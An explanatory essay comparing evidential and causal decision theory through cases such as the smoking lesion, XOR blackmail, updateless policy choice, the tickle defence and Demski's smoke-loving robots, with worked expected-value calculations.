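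The smoking lesion is still a weak case against conditioning. The 80% and 20% in the illustration have to come from people who do not choose by conditional expectation. If everyone did, everyone with these beliefs would abstain, and smoking would carry no information about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares make this criticism themselves, add that the agent must also be ignorant of its own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. According to the tickle defence, an agent that already knows about its urge may learn nothing more about the lesion from its choice. Benja Fallenstein had similar doubts about using the smoking lesion as an objection to conditioning in AI systems, which would know their own utility functions, and looked for a case without that weakness.

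### XOR blackmail

*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that invests in the stock market. The agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the agent a letter, asking for $100 million, only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this. The case later became known as XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

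Simpler numbers show the structure. Let the disaster have probability 0.01 and cost 2, and let the researcher ask for 1. Once the agent has the letter, paying implies that there is no disaster, and refusing implies that there is one. So

E[U | letter, pay] = −1

E[U | letter, refuse] = −2

and the agent pays. The 0.01 has dropped out of the calculation. The agent would pay any sum below the cost of the disaster, even if the disaster had begun as a one-in-a-million possibility.

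Paying does nothing to prevent the disaster, and agents that pay do much worse on average:

| What the agent does on receiving the letter | If there is a disaster (0.01) | If there is no disaster (0.99) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | no letter, −2 | letter, −1 | −1.01 |
| Refuses | letter, −2 | no letter, 0 | −0.02 |

An agent that pays and an agent that refuses suffer the disaster equally often, but the one that pays also loses 1 in almost every case where nothing was wrong. With Fallenstein's figures, the average loss is $100.2 million for an agent that pays and $0.6 million for one that refuses.

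*Termite dilemma*, a short account of a termite version of the problem, describes the consequences for the sender. She can check which evidential agents in town have termite-free buildings and collect money from each of them. She cannot collect from an agent that refuses to pay, and she can truthfully send it a letter only when its building has termites, which gives it a free warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent pays even if it understands its own motives perfectly and already expects to pay, so self-knowledge does not help here as it might with the smoking lesion. Because the prediction is accurate whatever the agent does, refusing still implies a disaster. The agent refuses only if it assigns a probability of exactly zero to paying.

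The case also applies to agents that are uncertain of their own output. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski considered an agent that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, has a description of its own source code and conditions on its action. The agent follows the chicken rule, so it can't predict that it will pay, but it knows that the researcher has predicted it correctly. Its expectation is therefore still higher given that it pays, so it pays, making the same error even though it conditions on a logical sentence instead of a physical action.

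Before the letter arrives, the same agent would rather not receive it. Demski points out that if the agent knew of the scheme in advance, it would send the researcher's emails to the spam folder and block her calls. In the example above, blocking the letter raises the agent's expected value from −1.01 to −0.02. Reading the letter and refusing would be even better, because the agent could then use the warning, but it cannot trust itself to refuse.

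An evidential agent can also pay to avoid information in Newcomb's problem. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. If the agent sees the contents, it will take both boxes whatever they are. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, the agent expects £51,000 if it doesn't pay, and £950,000 − £100,000 = £850,000 if it pays and then takes one box, so it pays.

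### Paying for more bad news

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) say they think Newcomb's problem is the wrong case for showing that evidential decision theory mismanages news. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also takes one box, even though it gives no weight to news as such. An agent that pays to avoid being shown the contents of the box at least protects itself from a later choice that it now regards as a mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case where the payment achieves nothing.

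In one example, a prisoner named John has captors who secretly tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

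To avoid a dispute about how to reason from repeated identical experiences, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin. It determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round, so John never has the same experience twice. Suppose the light he sees is dim. If he is someone who refuses, the probability of his seeing a dim red light at some point is 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so

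P(torture | refuse) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

If he is someone who pays, some of the lights that would have been green are now red. The two probabilities rise to 0.945 and 0.145, and

P(torture | pay) = 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867

An evidential agent that cares much more about torture than money will therefore pay. Paying makes red lights more common, so each one is slightly weaker evidence of torture. But the coin landed before John saw any light, and the overall probability of torture is 1/2 whether or not he pays.

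The case requires only that John be confident he will behave consistently, not that there be an extraordinary predictor. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the relevant evidence is what John actually chooses, regardless of what he felt beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the verdict would plausibly change if a choice also had to be ratifiable, meaning that it looks best by causal evaluation after the agent has updated on making it. They doubt this condition because in some problems no option meets it.

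### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Soares and Fallenstein propose a repair that applies to both the blackmail and the lights. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It evaluates policies using the beliefs it had before making any of those observations, then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what it sees. Wei Dai introduced this approach, called updateless choice, in 2009 as part of updateless decision theory. Such an agent can still use conditional expectations, by choosing the policy π with the highest E[U | π].

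In XOR blackmail, the agent compares the two averages in the table, −1.01 for paying and −0.02 for refusing, so it chooses to refuse and does so when a letter arrives. Before any light has flashed, John gives torture a probability of 1/2 under either policy. Paying would cost him $1.09 on average and gain him nothing, so he chooses not to pay.

The repair works because the disaster and the agent's policy are independent until the agent conditions on the letter. The letter depends on both, and learning about a common effect of two independent things makes them informative about each other. For example, if an alarm sounds when exactly one of two independent switches is on, anyone who hears the alarm and sees one switch knows the position of the other. An updateless agent evaluates its policy without conditioning on the letter, so it treats the disaster as independent of its policy.

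The smoking lesion is different because, in the figures given earlier, the lesion and smoking are correlated before the agent observes anything. Going back to earlier beliefs therefore leaves −64 and −26 unchanged. Updateless choice removes correlations created by an observation, so an agent that starts with the wrong correlations needs another remedy.

Soares and Fallenstein have a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent that selects a policy can always imitate one that updates, by selecting the policy of acting on all its observations in the usual way, but an updating agent cannot always do the reverse. The benefit is clearest when a blackmailer threatens real harm only to agents she predicts will give in. Evidential and causal agents both pay once the threat has arrived, since paying is less bad than the harm, whereas an agent that has chosen the policy of refusing never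 receives the threat.

A drawback of being updateless is that the agent sometimes has to act against its current expectations. Once it has received the XOR letter, the conditional expectation is −2 for refusing and −1 for paying. An updateless agent still refuses, because it relies on a calculation made from beliefs it no longer holds.

### When the agent starts with the proof

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), an essay on how to make functional decision theory precise, describes a version of the blackmail in which going back is much harder. In "logical XOR blackmail", very early in its life and before it has thought of choosing policies in advance, the agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money has no physical or logical influence on whether the agent dies. But conditioning still favours burning it, because the agent survives given that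 it burns the money and dies given that it does not.

In the ordinary case, the letter arrives on a particular day, and the agent can evaluate its policies by what it believed the day before. Here, the agent has never chosen a policy while ignorant of the proof. If the proof follows from its initial axioms and is short enough to see at once, it may never have been ignorant of it. An updateless agent would have to construct an artificial state of ignorance by forgetting a fact of logic while keeping whatever else it needs to reason. The essay suggests that an agent built on a logical inductor could use the market's prices from an earlier day. That works only if there was a day when the market had not yet taken the proof into account, and someone still has to decide how far back to go.

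*Operationalizing FDT* lists several responses without settling on one. A person with strong evidential intuitions may burn the money. Others may refuse because they would have wanted to commit themselves before finding the proof, or because burning the money does not bring about survival. Another response is to reject the case, because an agent that never updates on observations could not have learned the disjunction from an honest predictor's letter, and it is hard to see how the agent could deduce the disjunction if the two events had no logical connection. The essay adds that this answer may not be good enough, since a judgement about what would be right in a conceivable situation perhaps shouldn't depend on whether the situation can arise.

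Two rules that an agent might follow once it has a graph of logical dependencies lead to different actions in this case. Under both rules, the agent forgets everything downstream of its action. If it then simply conditions on the action, it burns the money, according to the essay. It keeps the $10 if it also cuts the arrows leading into the action before conditioning. Forgetting what the action influences does not remove a correlation between the action and something the action does not influence.

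### Where conditioning does well

The counterexamples to evidential decision theory count for less because causal decision theory has counterexamples too. Levinstein and Soares (2020) hold in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that both theories face them. The usual ones against causal decision theory are Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same agent.

Conditioning can also favour cooperation between players who are merely alike. In one example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a suspect is 80% confident that its partner will choose as it does. Its conditional expectation is 2.4 years in prison if it stays silent and 4 if it confesses. It therefore stays silent, although confessing would shorten its sentence whatever the partner did.

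Cases with exact copies favour conditioning even more. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a case in which someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. The agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press a button, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. Since all three must do the same thing, conditioning gives $997 for pressing and nothing for not pressing. A causal agent treats the other two copies' actions as fixed. If they both press, it gets the $1,000 whether or not it presses, and if neither does, its press alone is not enough to earn the money, so either way it saves $1 by not pressing.

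Yudkowsky and Soares add a case in which Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will come for it there. Staying put is free, fleeing costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000. The agent can also pay $1 for a truly random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. By conditional expectation, staying is worth $0, fleeing is worth −$1,000, and letting the coin decide is worth $499,499. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its own, so it thinks it has at least an even chance of surviving in one of the cities. It therefore refuses the coin, even though it knows that Death will be in whichever city it chooses without one.

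In each of these examples, a defender of conditioning can reject the critic's claim that the agent's choice has no influence on the other facts. If a copy runs A(), the output of A() determines what the copy does much as it determines what the agent does. A suspect who is merely similar is a harder case, because the resemblance may come from a shared upbringing rather than a shared computation, which would make the case more like the lesion. Since conditioning uses both kinds of correlation, its defenders have to argue either that using both is right or that an agent with good enough beliefs would not find the lesion's correlation.

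Defenders of one-boxing also argue that agents who take one box get rich. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He tried to turn the argument around by imagining a predictor who leaves a million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. No such predictor is possible, because once she has credibly announced that she will reward a choice, that choice has the higher conditional expectation and is no longer irrational by those standards. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

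Isaacs and Levinstein think that John's case settles the dispute. Prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as prisoners who refuse, and they have less money. In XOR blackmail, which agents do better depends on whom one counts. Agents that refuse are richer by 0.99 on average across all agents, but among agents holding a letter, those that pay have lost 1 and those that refuse have lost 2. An evidential agent with a letter can therefore still ask the refusers why they aren't rich, and the refusers can answer that most agents like them never received a letter.

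### Arguing from verdicts

All these arguments start from a judgement about what the agent should do and use it to assess the theory. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, thinks this is backwards. To say that someone should smoke is to say that there are decisive reasons for smoking, so any justification has to come from those reasons, and the strength of one's conviction adds nothing to it. On his view, intuitions about cases can help us find possible reasons, but we then have to assess those reasons on their own merits.

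Applied to the smoking lesion, the method yields a plausible reason, that one shouldn't choose an act just because it would be good news. The twin prisoner's dilemma suggests a reason to cooperate, that the other player is logically guaranteed to do the same. But cooperating for that reason also looks like choosing an act because it would be good news. One can avoid this objection by saying that a decision-maker is an algorithm and so acts wherever the algorithm runs. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be a human being, and that people shouldn't change their account of what they are just to get the verdict they wanted about twins. He is willing to consider accepting that good news can be a reason to act if nothing else justifies cooperation and the case for evidential reasoning is strong enough.

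Some arguments for evidential reasoning don't start from particular cases. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions that evidential reasoning needs no concept of causation, which philosophers have found hard to define. Under a standard theory of utility, an act's conditional expectation is its desirability, so a causal theorist must say that rational agents sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts. DiGiovanni cites Joe Carlsmith's argument that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it's not obvious why making a difference to the past should be stranger than making a difference to the future. DiGiovanni doesn't fully endorse this argument, but it is the kind he wants.

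One objection to DiGiovanni's method is that a strong intuition might be tracking a good reason that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts that this is possible but doubts that it happens reliably in decision theory, where people seldom find out whether such intuitions were right.

DiGiovanni's criticism is strongest for the smoking lesion and ice cream cases, where the argument against conditioning rests largely on the feeling that abstaining is silly. It is weaker for XOR blackmail, where the agent's own conditional expectations favour refusing before the letter arrives and paying afterwards, so one can fault the agent without relying on an outsider's verdict. DiGiovanni could still resist, because he is also wary of criticising preferences for the pattern of choices they produce over time. He argues that an agent that dislikes the pattern can commit itself in advance without changing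 its theory of what makes a choice good. But the agent in logical XOR blackmail never had the opportunity to do so.

Pruss's second ice-cream case casts doubt on the opposite rule, that an agent should ignore everything its choice reveals about facts it cannot influence. The gene still makes people likely to choose flavour A, but now everyone who has it enjoys A and dislikes B, while everyone else has the reverse tastes. The agent cannot tell in advance which flavour it will like, but it has a 3/4 chance of carrying the gene, so causal decision theory recommends A. Suppose, though, that 90% of carriers choose A and 90% of non-carriers choose B, and score a pleasant taste as 1 and an unpleasant one as −1. Someone who has chosen A can expect about 0.93 from the taste, and someone who has chosen B can expect 0.5, so both can expect to be glad of their choice.

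Pruss concludes that either choice is acceptable. He suggests permitting an option if causal decision theory would permit it once the agent had updated on choosing it. In his first ice-cream case, this rule still recommends the tastier flavour, because the gene does the same harm whichever flavour the agent eats. The agent's choice is evidence about which flavour it will enjoy and how it will die, but the agent gives weight only to the evidence about enjoyment.

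## Does knowing one's own motives remove the errors?

In the smoking lesion problem, the urge to smoke is the sign of the lesion, so someone who badly wants a cigarette already has most of the evidence that smoking seems to provide. Acting on the urge may add nothing. In the early 1980s, defenders of evidential decision theory generalized this into the tickle defence, which holds that an agent aware of its own motives learns nothing more from its action about what caused them. Such an agent could choose by conditional expectation and still do what causal decision theory recommends.

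### Screening off the lesion

The name comes from an imaginary signal. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the opaque box is full. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the tickle screens off the contents of the box from the choice. Once the agent knows whether it feels the tickle, it learns nothing more about the box's contents from its choice. Real agents rarely get such signals, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute. He called it a metatickle, a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires.

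The lesion figures from the previous section show how it works. Half of all people have the lesion, 90% of those with it have the urge to smoke, and 10% of those without it do. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge. Therefore

P(lesion | urge) = (0.5 · 0.9) / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9

and this stays at 0.9 whether or not the person smokes. An agent that notices its urge has the conditional expectations

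E[U | urge, smoke] = 10 − 0.9 · 100 = −80

E[U | urge, abstain] = −0.9 · 100 = −90

so it smokes. Abstaining no longer brings good news about the lesion, and only the 10 that smoking is worth remains.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument. Let C be the hidden cause, A the action, and T the proposition that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that C can influence a rational agent's action only by influencing what the agent believes and wants. Once T is given, C makes no difference to the action:

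P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

An agent that knows T gives it probability 1, so conditioning on T changes nothing and P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A). The action is no longer evidence about C, or about anything correlated with the action only through C.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about how C works. A gene might instead affect how the agent decides, for example by disposing people to find evidential decision theory convincing, and a description of the agent's beliefs and desires could leave that out. Eells answered that a rational agent will think its rationality has much stronger causes, such as its training, and will treat any effect of C on its decision rule as negligible.

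Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of evidential decision theory, reached a similar position without mentioning hidden causes. In his view, an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, when it already has a good idea of what it will do, so the act adds almost no evidence. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, counts Paul Horwich as another philosopher who thinks ordinary conditional probabilities can give the causal answer wherever that answer looks right.

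### When the two theories can differ

The defence is one case of a more general fact about Pearl's do-operator, which cuts the arrows leading into the action. Let w stand for the direct causes of the decision. Then

E[U | do(A=a)] = Σ P(w) · E[U | A=a, w], summed over the possible w.

If the agent has observed w, the sum has a single term, the agent's ordinary conditional expectation. Evidential and causal agents can therefore disagree only where some cause of the decision is unobserved. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski considers reading causal decision theory as a correction for this kind of ignorance. On this reading, an ideal agent would not need the correction because it could condition on every input to its decision. An agent that cannot do so instead cuts the links that the missing observations would have screened off.

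A reader of Demski's essay tried to show that the theories also differ for agents without any obvious defect. An agent can attempt a mission that brings 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It starts with a 50% chance of success, but for a cost of 10 it can run a calculation that will move this to either 1% or 99%. Running the calculation and then trying only if the answer is 99% has an expected value of

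0.5 · (0.99 · 100 − 0.01 · 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

while trying straight away has an expected value of −450. The reader thought that an evidential agent could not settle on always running the calculation. If it did, it would only ever try after a favourable answer, so trying straight away would look like a sign of a 99% chance of success. The reader therefore expected it to run the calculation usually but sometimes to try without it. Demski replied that an evidential agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it has not run the calculation. Given that fact, trying is a terrible sign. The reader accepted this, and suggested that the example still illustrates how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories come apart.

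The direct causes of a deterministic program's decision determine what it does. If the program met the condition about observed causes by knowing all of them, and had worked out what followed, it would assign probability zero to every other action, and its conditional expectations for those actions would be undefined. The tickle defence therefore suits an agent that knows its motives but has not yet worked out which action they lead to.

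Such an agent can still learn a lot from its output. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has run A() to the end and so knows what it returns. The agent may know every belief and desire that goes into A() without knowing this. Its output therefore remains evidence about the prediction even after it has taken account of its motives. The output is likewise evidence about the researcher's prediction in XOR blackmail. Huttegger allows that the defence can fail when the agent believes that the predictor knows more than it does about how it decides.

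Eells and Jeffrey wanted the defence to cover Newcomb's problem too, so that an evidential agent would take both boxes. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), uses the defence more selectively. He applies it to the medical cases, where the hidden cause plausibly works through desires. But he defends the evidential answer in a prisoner's dilemma between similar players, pointing out that their likeness may lie in how they reason or carry out decisions, which knowledge of one's desires does not screen off.

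### Whether deliberation gets that far

Eells said little at first about how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled the process and found that it can stall. Take Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs, and let g be the difference between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing. Then

E[U | one box] − E[U | both boxes] = $1,000,000 · g − $1,000

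and the two options are equally good when g = 0.001.

In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident that it will take whichever option currently looks better, and g shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes sure of either option. An undecided agent starts with a large g, so it leans towards one box. As it leans further, it takes more of its own inclination into account and g shrinks. When g reaches 0.001, neither option looks better and deliberation stops. The agent is then almost certain that it will take one box, but it has no reason to become completely certain. An agent that starts out nearly sure of taking both boxes ends up taking both. Causal decision theory recommends both boxes to every agent, so this result falls short of the agreement that Eells had promised.

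Eells responded by giving the agent some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this changes the theory, since an agent's impatience is a preference that evidential decision theory would normally count in its utilities. Huttegger instead drops Skyrms's assumption that g depends on how certain the agent is of its choice. In his model, the agent keeps examining its attitudes as long as its action still seems to be evidence about the box, even if the two options are tied. The difference g then falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and the agent becomes certain it will take both boxes. Huttegger adds that Skyrms's resting point is fragile, because a slight further fall in g would restart deliberation.

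Khan tested the same model on Death in Damascus, which is the earlier case of Death and the two cities without the coin. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1, so a simple evidential agent stays put to avoid that loss. A causal agent that keeps revising its beliefs as it deliberates may settle on fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Huttegger's agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem regardless of exactly how self-knowledge gradually removes the correlation, but those details can change the result in Death in Damascus. Khan finds that evidential and causal agents agree there only under further, questionable assumptions.

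### Agents that know too little about themselves

Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise agents that are only partly rational. Something besides such an agent's beliefs and desires might influence its choice, or the agent might be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until it acts.

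Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice requires more than people can manage. Causal decision theory requires the agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may be just as hard as introspection. He argues that anyone comparing the two theories as guides should compare them at their best. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs can be as unconscious and inarticulate as those beliefs themselves. An agent may therefore have the self-knowledge it needs without being able to put it into words.

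Ahmed's version of the defence assumes less. The agent only has to know enough about its desires and beliefs for its choice to stop mattering as evidence, and he calculates how confident it has to be in various cases. The same can be done for the lesion. Smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility and the lesion subtracts 100, so an evidential agent will smoke if doing so raises its probability of having the lesion by less than 0.1. Suppose introspection makes it 90% sure that it has the urge. Since people with the urge smoke 80% of the time and others 20%, its probability of having the lesion is about 0.88 if it smokes and 0.65 if it abstains. The difference is more than 0.1, so it abstains. If it is 97% sure, the two probabilities are about 0.89 and 0.81, so it smokes. It switches from abstaining to smoking at roughly 96%.

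That standard is demanding but far short of certainty, and it rises with how bad the lesion is. If the lesion lowered the agent's utility by 1,000, the agent would smoke only if the gap were below 0.01, and it would have to be more than 99% sure of its urge.

Huttegger says an agent acts with integrity when its choice depends only on its beliefs, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts as correct. He thinks the theories disagree only if the agent doubts its own integrity, and he grants that such doubts need not be irrational. But an agent that has them expects hidden factors to influence its choice, so it sees that choice partly as an outside observer would. He thinks causal decision theory gives this agent the right answer but doesn't make its position any more comfortable.

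*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses a case from Bas van Fraassen in which the hidden factor comes between the decision and the act. Two similar prisoners each decide what to do, but either might slip and do the opposite, and each believes that their slips are correlated. Suppose that both have decided to defect, that each has a 1% chance of slipping, and that they always slip together. With the payoffs used earlier for copies of one program, mutual cooperation is worth 2 and mutual defection 1. If one prisoner cooperates, both have slipped, so both cooperate. Each prisoner's conditional expectation is therefore 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, regardless of how small the chance of slipping is, even though each knows its own motives and decision perfectly.

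Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied that an agent should regard its slips as random. An agent that thinks its act will match the other prisoner's whatever it decides has little reason to consult a theory of choice. They added that the less random an agent believes its slips to be, the less appropriate it is to apply standards of rational choice, so a theory's errors in such cases count for less. Armendt disagrees because he sees no reason to excuse a theory for bad advice as long as deliberation still makes some difference to what the agent does.

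An agent that conditions on the output of A() is partly protected from this error, because a slip does not change what A() returns. Given the output "defect", the agent expects both players to defect apart from the occasional joint slip, so the chance of a slip no longer counts in favour of cooperating. The error would return only if a different kind of hidden influence affected the computation itself.

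### The value of leaving things alone

In causal terms, a tickle works because it lies on the path between a confounder and the action. A confounder affects two variables and so makes them correlated, as the lesion does with smoking and illness. Vassend thinks that conditioning on confounders cannot always replace causal reasoning.

Vassend's example is a system that works well if nobody interferes with it. For instance, a machine might have two switches, each either up or down. The first is equally likely to be in either position, and the second is built to copy it and does so 90% of the time. The machine works exactly when the switches match. Left alone, it works with probability 0.9. If someone forces the second switch into either position, that switch stops following the first, and the probability drops to 0.5. These figures are only an illustration, since Vassend deliberately gives no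 precise ones.

Two claims about this machine seem obviously true. Leaving it alone makes no difference to the probability that it works, and interfering lowers that probability. Yet an agent that uses a single probability distribution for everything, including its own acts, cannot ordinarily accept both. Its overall probability that the machine works is an average of the probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely it is to perform them. If one of these equalled the average and all the others were lower, the average would be lower than itself. An agent that thought it equally likely to leave the machine alone, force the switch up or force it down would have an overall probability of

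(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.63

and would have to say that leaving the machine alone raises this to 0.9. The two claims fit together only if the agent gives interfering no chance at all, in which case the ordinary formula for conditional probability has nothing to say about interfering.

A causal agent avoids this difficulty because it can keep 0.9 as a description of the undisturbed machine and compare each intervention with that. Knowing its own motives would not help the evidential agent, because the example has no confounder between its acts and the machine.

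With these figures, though, the evidential agent still makes the right choice, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend questions how the agent could justify the figures. He says that people often have no exact probabilities in such cases, and infer directly from the two claims that they should leave the machine alone. A defender can answer that evidential decision theory only specifies how to use conditional probabilities, and that the agent may obtain them by any means, including thinking about interventions. Vassend replies that the agent could then set its probability of illness given smoking to whatever causal reasoning recommends, leaving the two sides nothing to disagree about.

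This is a serious problem for philosophers who hoped to do without causation, but it matters less for an agent that needs only a number for each action. If the agent had dealt with many such machines, it could learn 0.9 and 0.5 from experience, without asking whether leaving a machine alone influences it.

### The smoke-loving robots

In the original lesion problem, the correlation would disappear if everyone chose by conditional expectation. Demski tried to fix this flaw by using robots with two components. One holds the robot's beliefs, and the other uses its utility function to calculate how good each action is. The belief component has no information about the utility function and cannot observe the calculation, so the robot acts on its preferences without knowing what they are.

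Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1, because of the expense. A hunter has a list of serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. All robots value being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this except their own type.

| | If destroyed | If spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
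| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Smoking does not endanger a robot, so a smoke-lover that reasons causally smokes. A smoke-lover that reasons evidentially treats smoking as a sign that it is on the hunter's list. The strength of that sign depends on how often the other smoke-lovers smoke, and they are all making the same calculation.

Let n be the share of robots that are smoke-lovers, and suppose that every robot explores by smoking with a small probability ε. The others smoke only when they explore. Let p be the probability that a smoke-lover smokes. Then

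P(smoke-lover | smokes) = np / (np + (1 − n)ε)

Since smoking is worth 10 and destruction costs 100, an evidential smoke-lover is indifferent when smoking raises its probability of being a smoke-lover by exactly 0.1. If smoking is rare, nearly every robot abstains, so the probability given abstaining is close to n. Writing p = kε gives

nk / (nk + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

With equal numbers of both types, n is 1/2 and k is 1.5, so smoke-lovers smoke only one and a half times as often as robots that dislike smoking. Smoke-lovers then make up 60% of smokers and about 50% of abstainers, and the bad news from this difference of 10 percentage points exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. If smoke-lovers smoked more than this, smoking would be worse news and they would cut down. If they smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of their type and they would all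 take it up.

The formula for k breaks down as n approaches 0.9, where k grows without limit. Above that, smoke-lovers smoke often enough that exploration hardly matters, and almost every smoker is a smoke-lover. Smoking then has an expected value of −90, so a smoke-lover is indifferent if its probability of being one given that it abstains is 0.9:

n(1 − p) / (1 − np) = 0.9

p = 10 − 9/n

For example, if 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, they smoke about 53% of the time. A reader confirmed both results with a simulation.

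With equal numbers and an exploration rate of 1%, evidential smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. Each gives up nearly all of the 10 that smoking is worth, and the hunter still destroys them. Choosing a policy in advance does not help, because the robots never had beliefs that usefully separated smoking from being a smoke-lover. One reader suggested that they could choose a policy that consults their utility function later, which would make them causal agents. Demski answered that robots of the other type, which dislike smoking, would object. Not knowing their type, they would expect such a successor to smoke. They would rather write their own tastes into it, which would reveal those tastes.

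Demski conceded that this is a bad way to build an agent, but defended it as a toy example and as a fair model of one way in which people do not know their own values. The example answers the complaint that the lesion correlation could not persist among evidential agents. But it does so by removing all introspection, so it gives little reason to expect the same mistake from a program that can inspect its own utility function.

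### When the causal agent does worse

Johannes Treutlein, who works on decision theory, replied that the same ignorance could also be used to argue against causal decision theory. In his variant, smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but later makes it ill, unless the hunter destroys it first. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 if it will be destroyed and −90 if not. It values abstaining at 0 either way, since these robots do not care whether they survive. The other robots value smoking at −100.

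Half the robots are smoke-lovers, and the hunter again destroys exactly those. A causal smoke-lover does not let its action inform it about its type, so it calculates

E[U | do(smoke)] = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (−90) = −40

and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that no robot of the other type would ever choose to smoke. If it smokes, then it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it, so

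E[U | smoke] ≈ 1 · 10 + 0 · (−90) = 10

and it smokes. It is right about its type, and it really does get the 10 that the causal robot misses.

Treutlein's evidential robot has to know in advance that smoking on purpose indicates a smoke-lover. If the robots learned only from experience, and had so far smoked only when exploring, half of past smokers would be smoke-lovers. An evidential robot would then also calculate −40 and abstain, so it would never produce the evidence that could change its mind. Smoking looks worthwhile only when more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. If there are as many smoke-lovers as other robots, this requires smoke-lovers to already smoke more than nine times as often as the rest.

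Another reader argued that the causal robot is right to abstain, and retold the story with a magic sword that helps good people do heroic deeds and afflicts evil people with lifelong itching. Nobody knows whether they are good or evil. By a good person's values, taking the sword is worth 10 if the taker is good and −90 if the taker is evil, the same figures as before, so a causal agent with these values takes it only if more than 90% of people are good. Someone in a largely evil society should surely leave it alone. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and infer that they were good, but the reader considers this extra information that the problem does not supply.

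The disagreement is about whether an agent may treat its own calculation as evidence about its utility function. The evidential robot never observes that function, yet its conclusion depends on it, because only a smoke-lover's calculation comes out at 10. Treutlein thought both kinds of robot calculate wrongly, because they allow that they may not be smoke-lovers but evaluate even that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. He suggested evaluating each possible type by its own utilities. Both types would then do the same calculation and act alike, so the action would no longer reveal a robot's type. But they would also stop acting on their tastes. In Demski's original problem, smoking would come to −45.5 and abstaining to −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it. In Treutlein's variant, smoking would come to −45 and no robot would smoke.

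Demski tried a compromise in which the robot updates on each action and then calculates how much better that action is than the alternative, with its type held fixed. This gives the right answer for his own robots, but Treutlein showed that it fails for the variant. If a robot that abstains has an even chance of being a smoke-lover, abstaining beats smoking by 40 for a robot that abstains, while smoking beats abstaining by only 10 for a robot that smokes.

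Demski later described a case with no hunters or missing components. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team is their favourite. They would love to own that team's mug and would hate any other. They also know that when they buy something on impulse, they nearly always pick the right team. Suppose there are five teams, the right mug is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and the fan's purchases are right 95% of the time. For each mug,

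E[U | buy] = 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 10 = 9

E[U | do(buy)] = 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 10 = −6

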